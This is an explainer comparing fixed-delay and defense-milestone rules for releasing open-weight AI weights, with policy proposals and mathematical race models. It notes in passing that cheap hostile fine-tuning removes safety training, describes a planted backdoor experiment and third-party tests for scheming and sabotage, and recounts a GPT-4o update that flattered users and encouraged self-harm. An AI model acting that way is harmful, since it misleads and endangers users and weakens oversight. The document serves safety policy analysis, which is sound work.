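# Fixed Delays and Defense Milestones for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

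## What are the two rules, and why delay the release of weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of what people call "open source" AI is only open-weight, because the developers do not publish the training data or pipeline.

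The alternative is closed deployment, in which people use the model only through servers its developer controls. A developer can begin with closed deployment and publish the weights later, and two kinds of rule can determine when. Under a fixed delay, the developer releases the weights a set time after a stated event, for example six months after the first customer gained access. Under a defense milestone, the developer releases them once the world's defenses meet a stated condition, for example once the operators of critical systems have installed fixes for the flaws the model can find.

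### What ends when the weights go out

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, limit their rate of use, check who they are and block them at any time, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developer can also withdraw a version. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

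Releasing the weights also weakens a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave those programs off. Others are part of the weights themselves, such as a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples, can undo these. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. One competent team can also strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to use.

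The contrast with closed deployment is not absolute. Users trick hosted models into answering requests they should refuse, and some closed developers sell fine-tuning services that can wear safeguards away. Running a very large model also costs money. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of the chips needed for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more in early 2025, though renting is cheaper to start with. But a closed developer that discovers a problem can still act on it.

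The simplest reason to delay is that a developer can release weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Waiting has some value as long as there is a real chance that the developer will learn more about the model or that the world will become better prepared for it. But waiting also delays people who would put the weights to good use, including defenders who want to inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines.

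### The adaptation buffer

Never releasing weights would avoid an irreversible step, but it would not keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, as the policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes between trying to control the frontier, meaning the best model at any given time, and trying to control a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Training a frontier model costs more every year, so few organisations can do it and governments can keep track of them. The first model to reach a fixed level of capability may also be enormously expensive, but the cost of reaching that level again then falls fast, because chips improve, training methods waste less computation and later developers can learn from earlier models. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing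 cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinks every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss people. Misusing AI for hacking or biological weapons requires a fixed level of capability, so Toner expects attempts to contain that capability permanently to become both more invasive and less effective.

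Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this limited period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She gives two ways to lengthen it. Limited, targeted efforts can delay wide availability, and she thinks the existing lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents already helps in this way. Better forecasting can also let defenders start work earlier. Her example is the uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

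A rule that delays the release of weights is an example of the first method. Closed deployment may also help a little with the second, since defenders who use the model see firsthand what it can do.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone may invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or operators of critical infrastructure may be very slow to change their practices. What one developer can achieve is also limited because attackers may have a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them a comparable capability while the weights stay closed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of release policies to show that giving selected defenders early access creates an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers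 acquire a substitute. Commey also warns more broadly that withholding delays only the actors who lack other routes, and these may include poorly funded defenders more often than well-funded attackers.

Developers have used time in this way before. Commey cites OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 as the standard early example. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners in April 2026 so that defenders could prepare for its hacking abilities, though the company had no plan to release it publicly later.

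### The two rules, part by part

A workable release rule must specify what event starts the wait, what ends it, what evidence is needed to end it, who decides, and what happens if that evidence never arrives.

| Part of the rule | Fixed delay | Defense milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | A dated event, such as the first day of closed deployment | The same event can start the wait, but its date does not determine the end |
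| What ends the wait | The passing of a set time | A stated condition of the world's defenses |
| Evidence required | Proof of the starting date | Measurements of the defense, such as the share of affected systems with a fix installed |
| Who decides | Nobody has to judge anything once the date is fixed | A certifier, the person or body that decides whether the defenses meet the condition |
| If the evidence is missing | The weights come out on the date regardless | The weights stay closed, unless the rule includes a backstop date on which waiting ends anyway |

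The last row probably matters most. If nobody knows the state of defenses, the weights are still released under a fixed delay but stay withheld under a milestone. If nobody collects the measurements, they can stay closed for years without anyone having judged them dangerous. The starting event also needs more care than it may seem to, because six months from the end of training, from the first paying customer, and from the day a competitor matches the model can be very different dates.

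Suppose a developer puts a model that finds flaws in widely used software into closed deployment on 1 January. The developer reports the flaws to the software's maintainers, they write fixes, and operators install them. On 1 July the fixes are running on half of the affected critical systems, so patch coverage is 50 percent. This slow pace would not be surprising. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reviews the months after Mythos and finds that new models have sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair.

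Under a six-month rule, the developer publishes the weights on 1 July regardless of patch coverage, and from that day anyone can download a tool that finds the flaws still open on the unpatched half of the systems. Under a rule worded "critical systems patched", the developer does not publish on that date. Read literally, this rule requires every system to be patched, which may never happen, so suppose the threshold is 95 percent. If operators keep installing fixes at the same pace, they reach it in mid-December. But operators usually patch the easy systems first. If they instead fix half of the remaining systems in each half-year, coverage goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5 percent and so on, and the unpatched share after *n* half-years is (1/2)^*n*. That share takes about 4.3 half-years to fall to 5 percent, or nearly 26 months from the start. Coverage on 1 July is the same in both cases, but the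 release dates are more than a year apart.

The milestone can also lead to an earlier release than the fixed delay. If operators had reached 95 percent by 1 March, the weights would have come out then under the milestone rule, while the fixed delay would have kept them closed for another four months with little left to patch. Neither rule as worded would change the release date if a competitor published an equally capable model on 1 April.

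### Conditions on the model and conditions on the world

A capability threshold is a condition on what the model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It can determine whether a model needs a waiting period, but it is a poor way to end one, because a finished model does not become less capable while its developer waits. If anything, people learn to get more out of it. A defense milestone measures the world around the model, which can change during the wait.

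The framework from Tse and colleagues allows for both. A model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it and the actors who might misuse it together determine the level of exposure, and society's resilience determines how much exposure is tolerable. The same model can therefore be too risky to release at one time and acceptable at another. The components of resilience they list include stronger cybersecurity infrastructure and mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. The framework gives a reason to wait for a milestone but doesn't define one, because Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgment across the four factors instead of a test for each, and such a judgment is difficult to write down as the event that ends a wait.

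Safeguards inside the model do not improve the world's defenses. The most durable safeguard so far seems to be filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because fine-tuning has more trouble restoring what the model never learned. Even then, a user can give the model the missing text while it runs. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, a developer of open-weight models, also treats the safety of the model and the readiness of the ecosystem as separate questions.

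A release from August 2026 shows how easily the two rules can be mixed. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that full publication came only after safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. So the wait combined a short fixed period with a condition on the developer's own work. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A defense milestone would have made the release depend on repairing those flaws, but none of these accounts mentions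 such a condition.

### Marginal risk

How much a delay can achieve depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with downloadable models and other existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it: identify the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defenses, look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily society can defend against the addition, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Their preliminary analysis rated the added risk from automated flaw-finding as low, partly because they knew of no case in which attackers had used open models for it. The GLM-5.3 delay suggests that this judgment, made in early 2024, is now well out of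 date. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, an argument in favour of open models, claims that within weeks of the Mythos announcement two security firms obtained comparable results with older open-weight models. If so, withholding another model with the same skill would gain defenders little, at least for that skill. But as Commey cautions, a model that can replace another for finding flaws may not be able to replace it for carrying out an intrusion unaided. Marginal risk can also fall during a delay without any action by defenders, because other developers have released models in the meantime. Total risk may still be rising, because small additions from successive releases can accumulate even when each looks acceptable by itself, as Tse and colleagues note.

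## How have policy proposals framed the choice?

Proposals that set a delay in days or months mostly reserve that time for the developer or the government rather than for the people who defend hospitals, banks or DNA suppliers. Proposals that set a condition for release are designed with those defenders in mind, but don't specify how anyone would establish that the defenses are ready. Opponents of both approaches argue that developers should be free to publish unless someone has strong evidence of harm.

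### Proposals that name a length of time

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law under which any laboratory that deploys a frontier model must also publish the weights of a smaller related model, called an analog model, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data as the large model and then teach it to imitate the large model's outputs (distillation). Outside researchers could develop safety methods on the analog and apply them to the large model. The evidence that methods transfer in this way comes from small models. In one experiment, researchers switched off a planted back door in a model with 0.5 billion parameters by adjusting the model's internal activity. A translated version of the adjustment cut the back door's success rate in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters from about 100 percent to under 5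 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that behaviour which appears only at frontier scale may not show up in an analog.

The laboratory would have to publish the analog one to three months after it deploys the large model. The delay gives the laboratory time to add safeguards to the large model and look for dangerous behaviour in it, while outside researchers still get the analog early enough to be useful. The plan assigns no tasks during those months to defenders such as software maintainers and DNA synthesis companies, and it doesn't estimate how long they would need. The one-to-three-month range isn't based on a calculation, and Upadhyay and colleagues recommend pilot programmes to try other lengths. The range also doesn't carry over to the release of a full-size model, because an analog is by design much weaker than the model it comes from.

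It is also unclear whether one month is the earliest permitted date or just a typical one. Three months is a deadline, which regulators could enforce with fines, public notices of non-compliance and suspensions of the laboratory's future releases. But before publishing, the laboratory must also run a security evaluation to check that the analog does not help people copy the large model's capabilities or practise attacks on its safeguards. If the analog fails this evaluation in the last week of the third month, the laboratory must either miss the deadline or publish a model it has just found unsafe. The plan does not specify which, as any rule with both a date and a test needs to.

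Upadhyay and colleagues present the plan as an alternative to safety measures that had drawn objections about innovation, including California's bill SB-1047 and the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development. Even the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 request for public comments on models with widely available weights drew the same objections.

The 30-day government review of closed models carries the most political weight. It comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may give the federal government access to a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their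 hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement for publishing a model.

NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release* describes the window as coming before public release, but the order places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Defenders' head start would be the time between those partners' access and everyone else's, and the order sets no length for that period. The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for only two days would still be within the framework.

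The 30-day period came out of bargaining. According to NDTV, an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, and companies wanted 14. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between the national security and anti-regulation camps inside the administration. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Neither account connects any of the three figures to how long a review takes or how long operators need to install fixes.

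The order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and set priorities for distributing patches. It also directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But nothing in the text links this defensive work to the release of a model, so a developer's 30 days could run out while the clearinghouse still had a long backlog of unfixed flaws. An effort to turn the order into a defense milestone would probably start with the clearinghouse, because it would hold the relevant records.

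On 4 August 2026, officials showed companies a framework detailing the review, but they have not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. The 30-day review would come with limits on employees' access to the models, storage in high-security environments and detailed logs of who gains access. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

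The awkward case is a developer that begins with closed deployment and publishes the weights later. Under the reported definition, officials could review the model while it is closed, but publishing the weights, which cannot be undone, would not trigger a review. A developer that published its weights on the first day would skip review altogether. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the exemption would also seem to cover the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Opinions differ on whether the exemption helps open-weight developers. They face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and open-weight companies do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

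The exemption appears to have held since then. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that officials had told the industry they were considering an extension to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, added that exempt models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability. However, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that in late November a White House official told Reuters the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. UDN's *開放權重AI模型 再成華府焦點*, also drawing on Reuters, describes the summer decision to exempt these models from the tests and mentions no change to it.

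One proposal sets the delay at zero. In *An open letter to Dario*, a personal blog post addressed to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Gold (2026) calls for a law requiring companies to release a model's weights the same day they offer it to the public. The law would not cover models kept inside the company, and governments could still get access to those. Gold presents this as a way to slow AI development, presumably because a company would hesitate to offer a product that it had to give away at once. The effect on defenders would depend on who counts as "the public". If a few hundred chosen organisations do not, a developer could still give defenders months of closed access before the law applied. Otherwise, giving them access would trigger the release of the weights, and defenders would get no head start.

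These figures can be compared with the lag that Raschka (2026) measured in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which is the number of days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 93 days on 3 December 2026, while Amazon's model Ergo trailed by 177. A frontier developer that published its weights after 30 days would therefore be well ahead of both. A developer that waited three months would publish at about the time an open-weight model with a similar score arrived anyway. However, these are overall scores, and a model can match another overall while lagging on the specific skill that motivated the delay.

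### Proposals that name a condition

The blog post *Thoughts on open source AI*, from the time of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, contains the clearest statement of a defense milestone. Its author claims no expertise and endorses the argument only about halfway. The proposal is based on responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw tells the affected parties first, gives them reasonable time to fix it, and only then publishes.

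When the protocol is applied to weights, evaluators first work out what significant new harms the model would make possible if everyone had it. They must have at least the tools that future users will have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed models, and they disclose what they find. The developer then works with whoever can make society robust against those harms. Once a certifier confirms this has happened, the developer may publish the weights. A developer that publishes earlier would count as a bad actor and might be liable for the damage.

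The post's main biological example is a model that can give a layperson usable instructions for making a new pathogen, including the names of DNA synthesis companies and laboratories that do not screen customers and orders. The proposed remedy is to shut those suppliers down or force them to screen orders with the help of a leading closed model. For a model that writes expert phishing messages (fraudulent messages tailored to their victims), the remedy is a freely available tool that detects such messages with very high reliability. In both cases the condition follows from a harm that evaluators have demonstrated, so the dispute shifts from whether AI is dangerous in general to a particular weakness and how to repair it. The repairs would be worth making even if this developer never published anything, because another model with the same ability could still become available. But the post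 does not specify how many suppliers must screen or how reliable "very high" is.

Unlike responsible disclosure, the protocol deliberately bars the developer from setting a deadline. If a repair needs ten years of technical progress, the weights stay closed for ten years, and if no repair is possible, they stay closed for good. For Llama 2, the author thought evaluators would probably find no significant new harm, in which case the developer could publish right away.

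Removing the deadline also removes the pressure on defenders. A software company that knows a flaw will become public in three months has a strong reason to fix it. Under the protocol, a DNA supplier that does nothing faces no penalty, and only the developer loses. To address this, the author suggests that governments fine companies that are too slow to make the necessary changes. Such fines would need a separate law and a regulator for each industry.

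The post also leaves open who evaluates the model, who receives the findings, and who certifies that society is ready. A commenter objected that nobody has a reason to certify a release, so by default nobody will. A certifier will be blamed for approving a release that later goes wrong, but probably not for continuing to wait. The commenter also objected that the list of possible new harms is endless, so no evaluation could rule them all out, and that small developers could not afford a thorough evaluation. The author replied that the protocol was meant for foundation models, perhaps those above some threshold of training compute. That reply resolves the problem for most small developers but does not answer the other two objections.

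The author admits that the protocol could amount to a ban if models become very dangerous within a few years and the repairs take longer. If open-source advocates are right that such dangers are far off, it would only require developers to evaluate a model before publishing it. The author counts this as a strength, since people who disagree about the facts could agree on the rule in advance. This is a good argument for conditional rules, but it depends on a working certifier, because without one the protocol becomes a ban whichever side is right about the dangers.

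Two further assumptions look weaker now than when the post appeared. The first is that the best closed models will always be about two years ahead of open-weight ones and can catch what people attempt with them. The author estimated that Llama 2 was roughly 20 months behind, but Raschka's figures, which use a different measure, suggest a lead of three to six months. The second is that an evaluation stays valid after the release. The author worries that weights that are harmless today may become dangerous when combined with a stronger closed model released a few months later, and a commenter makes a similar point about better fine-tuning methods. A certifier would therefore have to judge whether the weights would remain safe when used with tools that do not exist yet.

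Thinking Machines also makes openness depend on the state of the world, but would widen access in stages. A limited group would first use the model through the company's servers. Monitored public access can follow, and open weights may come last, though the sequence need not include them. An intermediate stage is hosted fine-tuning, a service the company sells, in which customers adapt a model without holding its weights. Defenders with early access can find weaknesses and patch systems, vetted defenders with fine-tuning access can build tools that detect attacks, and monitored public use reveals patterns of misuse.

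This approach has an advantage over a single certificate because the closed period produces evidence about misuse and about what defenders can do. But the company acknowledges that it has not defined what would justify moving from one stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process, or how to measure the ecosystem's readiness. It promises a more detailed framework, but for now the developer makes these decisions without a written standard. The company wants the stages to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant, though it names no dates.

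The only worked case is the company's release of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it judged by the risk the models would add, not by readiness. The company tested the models in three ways. Its own evaluations covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, a broad range of misuse, and harmful prompts in text, image and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations got early access: Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the models. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. It reported that these versions gave no more help with dangerous tasks than existing open-weight models do. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add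 material risk.

That is a judgment of marginal risk. It required no proof that any defense was in place, only that defenders already faced open-weight models at or above Inkling's level. The statement compares results without giving scores, so readers cannot tell how close the comparison was. The reasoning works only for a model behind the leaders, as the company seems to accept when it writes that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier. A developer with the strongest model in some dangerous field would have nothing to compare it with and would need a measure of readiness, which is still missing.

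*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, it would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Alternatively, researchers would work with it in a sandbox without holding the weights. A model that nobody can release safely would stay closed. National AI safety institutes would lead work on the thresholds, possibly using safety cases, which are structured arguments that link a safety claim to its evidence. Their report contains no numerical thresholds or timetable.

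Özcan and colleagues also list many defenses for society to build, including teams that monitor AI-related incidents, tighter oversight of laboratory equipment and precursor materials, and exercises that simulate attacks with open-weight models. In the scheme as written, this work runs alongside the tiers and is meant to reinforce the control of models, not replace it. They do not state that finishing any of it would move a model up a tier, so a country could complete the whole list without bringing any release closer. Their condition is therefore mainly about the model and its safeguards.

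Two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation, show how hard a certifier's job would be. The National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, such as those for engineering proteins, while RAND tested general language models and warned that these were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still took substantial expertise, but the National Academies report supports continued monitoring and the RAND report supports early prevention. A certifier for a biodefense milestone could reach opposite decisions about the same model depending on which report they cited.

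The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, combines the two approaches. Models that pass independent risk evaluations would be released with open weights on a predictable schedule.

### The case for openness by default

A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), argues against any standing gap between closed and open models, including the enforced gaps that some researchers call "precautionary friction". It holds that estimates of the probability and consequences of frontier models' risks are too uncertain to justify restrictions, and cites the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which found it unclear how AI affects the balance between attackers and defenders. It argues that waiting also does harm, because users who depend on a few companies for an essential technology cannot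 inspect it, adapt it properly or keep their data from the supplier. It concludes that regulators should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

The commentary would still accept a duty on frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document the reasons for their decision. It rejects only a wait that lasts until somebody has proved the model safe. It also stresses that much protection comes from outside the model, from banks that block suspicious payments, security firms that fix flaws and synthesis companies that control dangerous orders. The commentary treats this as a reason not to restrict models, but it is also the reason to have a defense milestone, under which developers release the weights once a check shows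 that those firms have done their part.

A month earlier, Özcan and colleagues had argued the opposite, that the lack of observed catastrophic misuse does not show open-weight models are safe, and that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake when a release is permanent. Events since then have also weakened the commentary's premise that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it is the kind of specific evidence the commentary called for. It does not undermine the commentary's general principle, which allows restrictions once the evidence is strong, but that principle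 does not address how long a restriction should last or what should end it.

The same dispute returned in Washington in 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang urged the government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight tools. Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also signed the letter. Amodei disagreed with parts of it and argued that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people turn public information into biological weapons. As The Straits Times makes clear, both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither position, as reported, includes a date or a condition for release.

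### The proposals by the parts of a release rule

| Proposal | Starting event | What ends the wait | Evidence required | Who decides | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog models (Upadhyay and colleagues) | Deployment of the large model | One to three months pass | The deployment date and a security evaluation of the analog | The law sets the period, the laboratory runs the evaluation, regulators enforce | Not stated |
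| US executive order and framework (The White House; Axios) | The government gets access to a closed model | Up to 30 days pass, then trusted partners get access | None for release; a classified test determines which models qualify | The developer; the director of the National Security Agency designates models | The developer may go ahead; open models are exempt |
| Same-day release (Gold) | A company offers the model to the public | No wait | None | The law | The weights come out regardless |
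| Disclosure protocol (*Thoughts on open source AI*) | Evaluation of a model that the developer wants to publish | Society is robust against the harms found | A list of harms and proof of the repairs, with no numbers | Left blank | The weights stay closed, without a time limit |
| Staged release (Thinking Machines) | Limited access through the company's servers | The evidence supports the next stage and the ecosystem is ready | Not yet defined | The developer | The model stays at its current stage |
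| Tiers of openness (Özcan and colleagues) | A developer considers release | Demonstrated safety sufficient for the tier | Risk assessment against thresholds that institutes have yet to write | Safety institutes lead on thresholds; the final decision-maker is not stated | Restricted access or none |
| Openness by default (AI Frontiers) | A developer decides to release | No wait, unless regulators impose a restriction | Strong evidence of harm, to justify a restriction | The developer, subject to regulators | The weights come out |

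## Which rule gives defenders the better head start?

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how often waiting would give defenders working protection before attackers could use the same capability. Two mathematical models published in 2026 make a rough estimate possible. For the same average wait, a milestone gives defenders a better chance than a fixed delay if the certifier judges it correctly. But a fixed delay of about a year does almost as well, and neither rule helps much if attackers can quickly get a comparable model.

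### A race between deployment and substitution

Commey treats a fixed delay as a race. At time zero the developer gives chosen defenders the model, and *t* years later it publishes the weights. The time defenders need to turn access into working protection is random. So is the time well-resourced attackers need to obtain a substitute, whether by theft, by training a copy on a hosted model's outputs, or by using another developer's release. Defenders get a head start only if their protection works before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

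Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy and *s* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, both per year. Commey assumes that each rate is constant, so the chance of finishing next week is the same however long the work has already taken. The average time to finish is then one divided by the rate. With exp(*y*) standing for *e* to the power *y*, the derivation has four steps:

1. The chance that defenders finish within a very short interval d*x* around time *x* is *m* exp(−*mx*) d*x*.
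2. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at time *x* is exp(−*sx*).
3. If the two are independent, the chance of both is the product, *m* exp(−(*m* + *s*)*x*) d*x*.
4. Adding up this product over every moment from zero to *t* gives the chance of a head start:

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the race ran to its end. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the release date. A longer delay raises only the second factor, so no delay can raise the result above *m*/(*m* + *s*).

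In Commey's example of a nearly useless delay, defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*s* = 4), and the model is released after one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or one ninth, and the second is about 0.99, so the chance is 11 percent. Even an endless delay could not raise it above one ninth, because that limit depends on how fast defenders work compared with attackers.

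### Replacing the date with a milestone

Commey recommends tying early access to milestones such as tested patches and protected assets, but does not calculate the benefit. The percentages below come from extending the formula and are not results from the paper.

Under a perfectly judged milestone, the developer publishes at the moment the defenders finish. Release can no longer come before they finish, so the second factor disappears and the chance of a head start is *m*/(*m* + *s*). In Commey's illustrative baseline, *m* is 2.5 a year and *s* is 0.95 a year, so defenders need 4.8 months on average and attackers about 12.6. These rates are assumed, not estimated from data. At these rates, the milestone gives defenders a head start 72 percent of the time, with an average wait of 0.4 years. A fixed delay of 0.4 years does so 54 percent of the time, and a fixed delay of one year 70 percent.

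The difference between the rules is the chance that nobody has finished by the release date, multiplied by the chance that defenders would have won if the race had continued. After 0.4 years, the race is still open in 25 percent of cases. Defenders would have won 72 percent of those, which gives the 18-point difference between 54 and 72 percent. After a year, the race is still open in only 3 percent of cases, so the difference is about 2 points.

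So the milestone mainly saves time. A fixed delay has to last about 15 months to come within one point of it. But the milestone makes the release date uncertain. The wait would be shorter than 3.3 months half the time but longer than a year in 8 percent of cases, which makes planning difficult for anyone who wants to build on the weights.

### Where the milestone loses its lead

A certifier can declare the milestone met when it is not. Suppose this happens at a constant rate *f* a year, and the developer publishes when it does. Defenders must then finish before both the attackers and the false certificate, and their chance of doing so falls to *m*/(*m* + *s* + *f*). In Commey's baseline, an *f* of about 0.11 lowers that chance to what a one-year delay would give them. Only about 4 percent of certificates would be false at that rate, and a developer eager to publish could easily cause that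 many. The milestone can tolerate far more false certificates if the alternative is a 0.4-year delay, which gives defenders a 54 percent chance. Their chance under the milestone would fall that low only if *f* reached about 1.16, when nearly a third of certificates would be false.

A fixed release date may also make defenders work faster. The comparison so far assumes the same *m* under both rules, but defenders who know that the weights will come out on 1 July have a reason to finish by then. Deadlines for disclosing software flaws rely on the same reaction. With a fixed delay of 0.4 years, defenders would have to deploy about 1.75 times as fast to reach the milestone's 72 percent, cutting their average time from 4.8 months to 2.7. With a one-year delay, a speed-up of about 10 percent would be enough.

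The formula also overstates the milestone's advantage because it covers a single representative deployment. Real milestones cover many organisations, and the slowest ones determine the date. If the rule waits for ten operators who work independently, each at Commey's baseline rate, the average wait grows from 4.8 to about 14 months. Each operator still has a 72 percent chance of being ready before the attackers, compared with 71 percent under a fixed delay of 14 months. The chance that all ten are ready in time is 36 percent under the milestone and 26 percent under the fixed delay. The rules are therefore nearly equal if attackers can harm only the operators they reach. If one unprotected operator is enough for a disaster, as it could be with a DNA supplier that fills any order, the milestone keeps a real advantage, though it still fails more often than it succeeds.

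In Commey's example with slow defenders and fast attackers, a milestone would barely raise the chance of a head start, from 11.0 to 11.1 percent, but would double the wait from one year to an average of two. For most of that time the attackers would already have a substitute. One remedy is to end the wait when either side finishes. That wouldn't change the chance of a head start, because which side finished first would already be settled, but it would cut the average wait to 1/(*m* + *s*), which is 2.7 months in this example and 3.5 months in the baseline.

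Such a clause would have to depend on substitutes that the developer can see, which include a rival's published weights but usually not stolen ones. Ending the wait also has a drawback that the race leaves out. Commey separates well-resourced attackers from opportunistic ones, and withholding delays the opportunistic ones for longer because they will not look hard for a substitute. That may be why Commey proposes that new foreign weights should prompt a review of the release decision rather than end the wait.

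### How long patching takes

The formula represents all of the defenders' work as one number. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) breaks that work into stages. In the paper's game, a laboratory first chooses how many rounds to keep a new model from attackers while defenders already have it. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more software flaws in seven-day rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which it can use in every later round. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on its model.

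The defender has more steps to complete, so giving both sides the same model favours the attacker. We can roughly estimate the times from the success rates that Landolt and colleagues use, since the average time for a step is one divided by its success rate. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the defender ships a patch after about ten weeks and the attacker has an exploit after about seven. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the defender ships first.

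Landolt and colleagues then calculate the laboratory's best choice in the game, weighing damage to defenders against a penalty for each week of delay. They repeat the calculation 150 times with slightly different success rates. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with one flaw at stake, giving defenders early access is the best choice in 95 percent of the runs. The median early-access window is 12 rounds, or 84 days, and most runs give between 9 and 15 rounds. The attacker strikes 23 percent less often than when the model is released to everyone at once. With two flaws, the best window doubles to 24 rounds, about 168 days, because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time.

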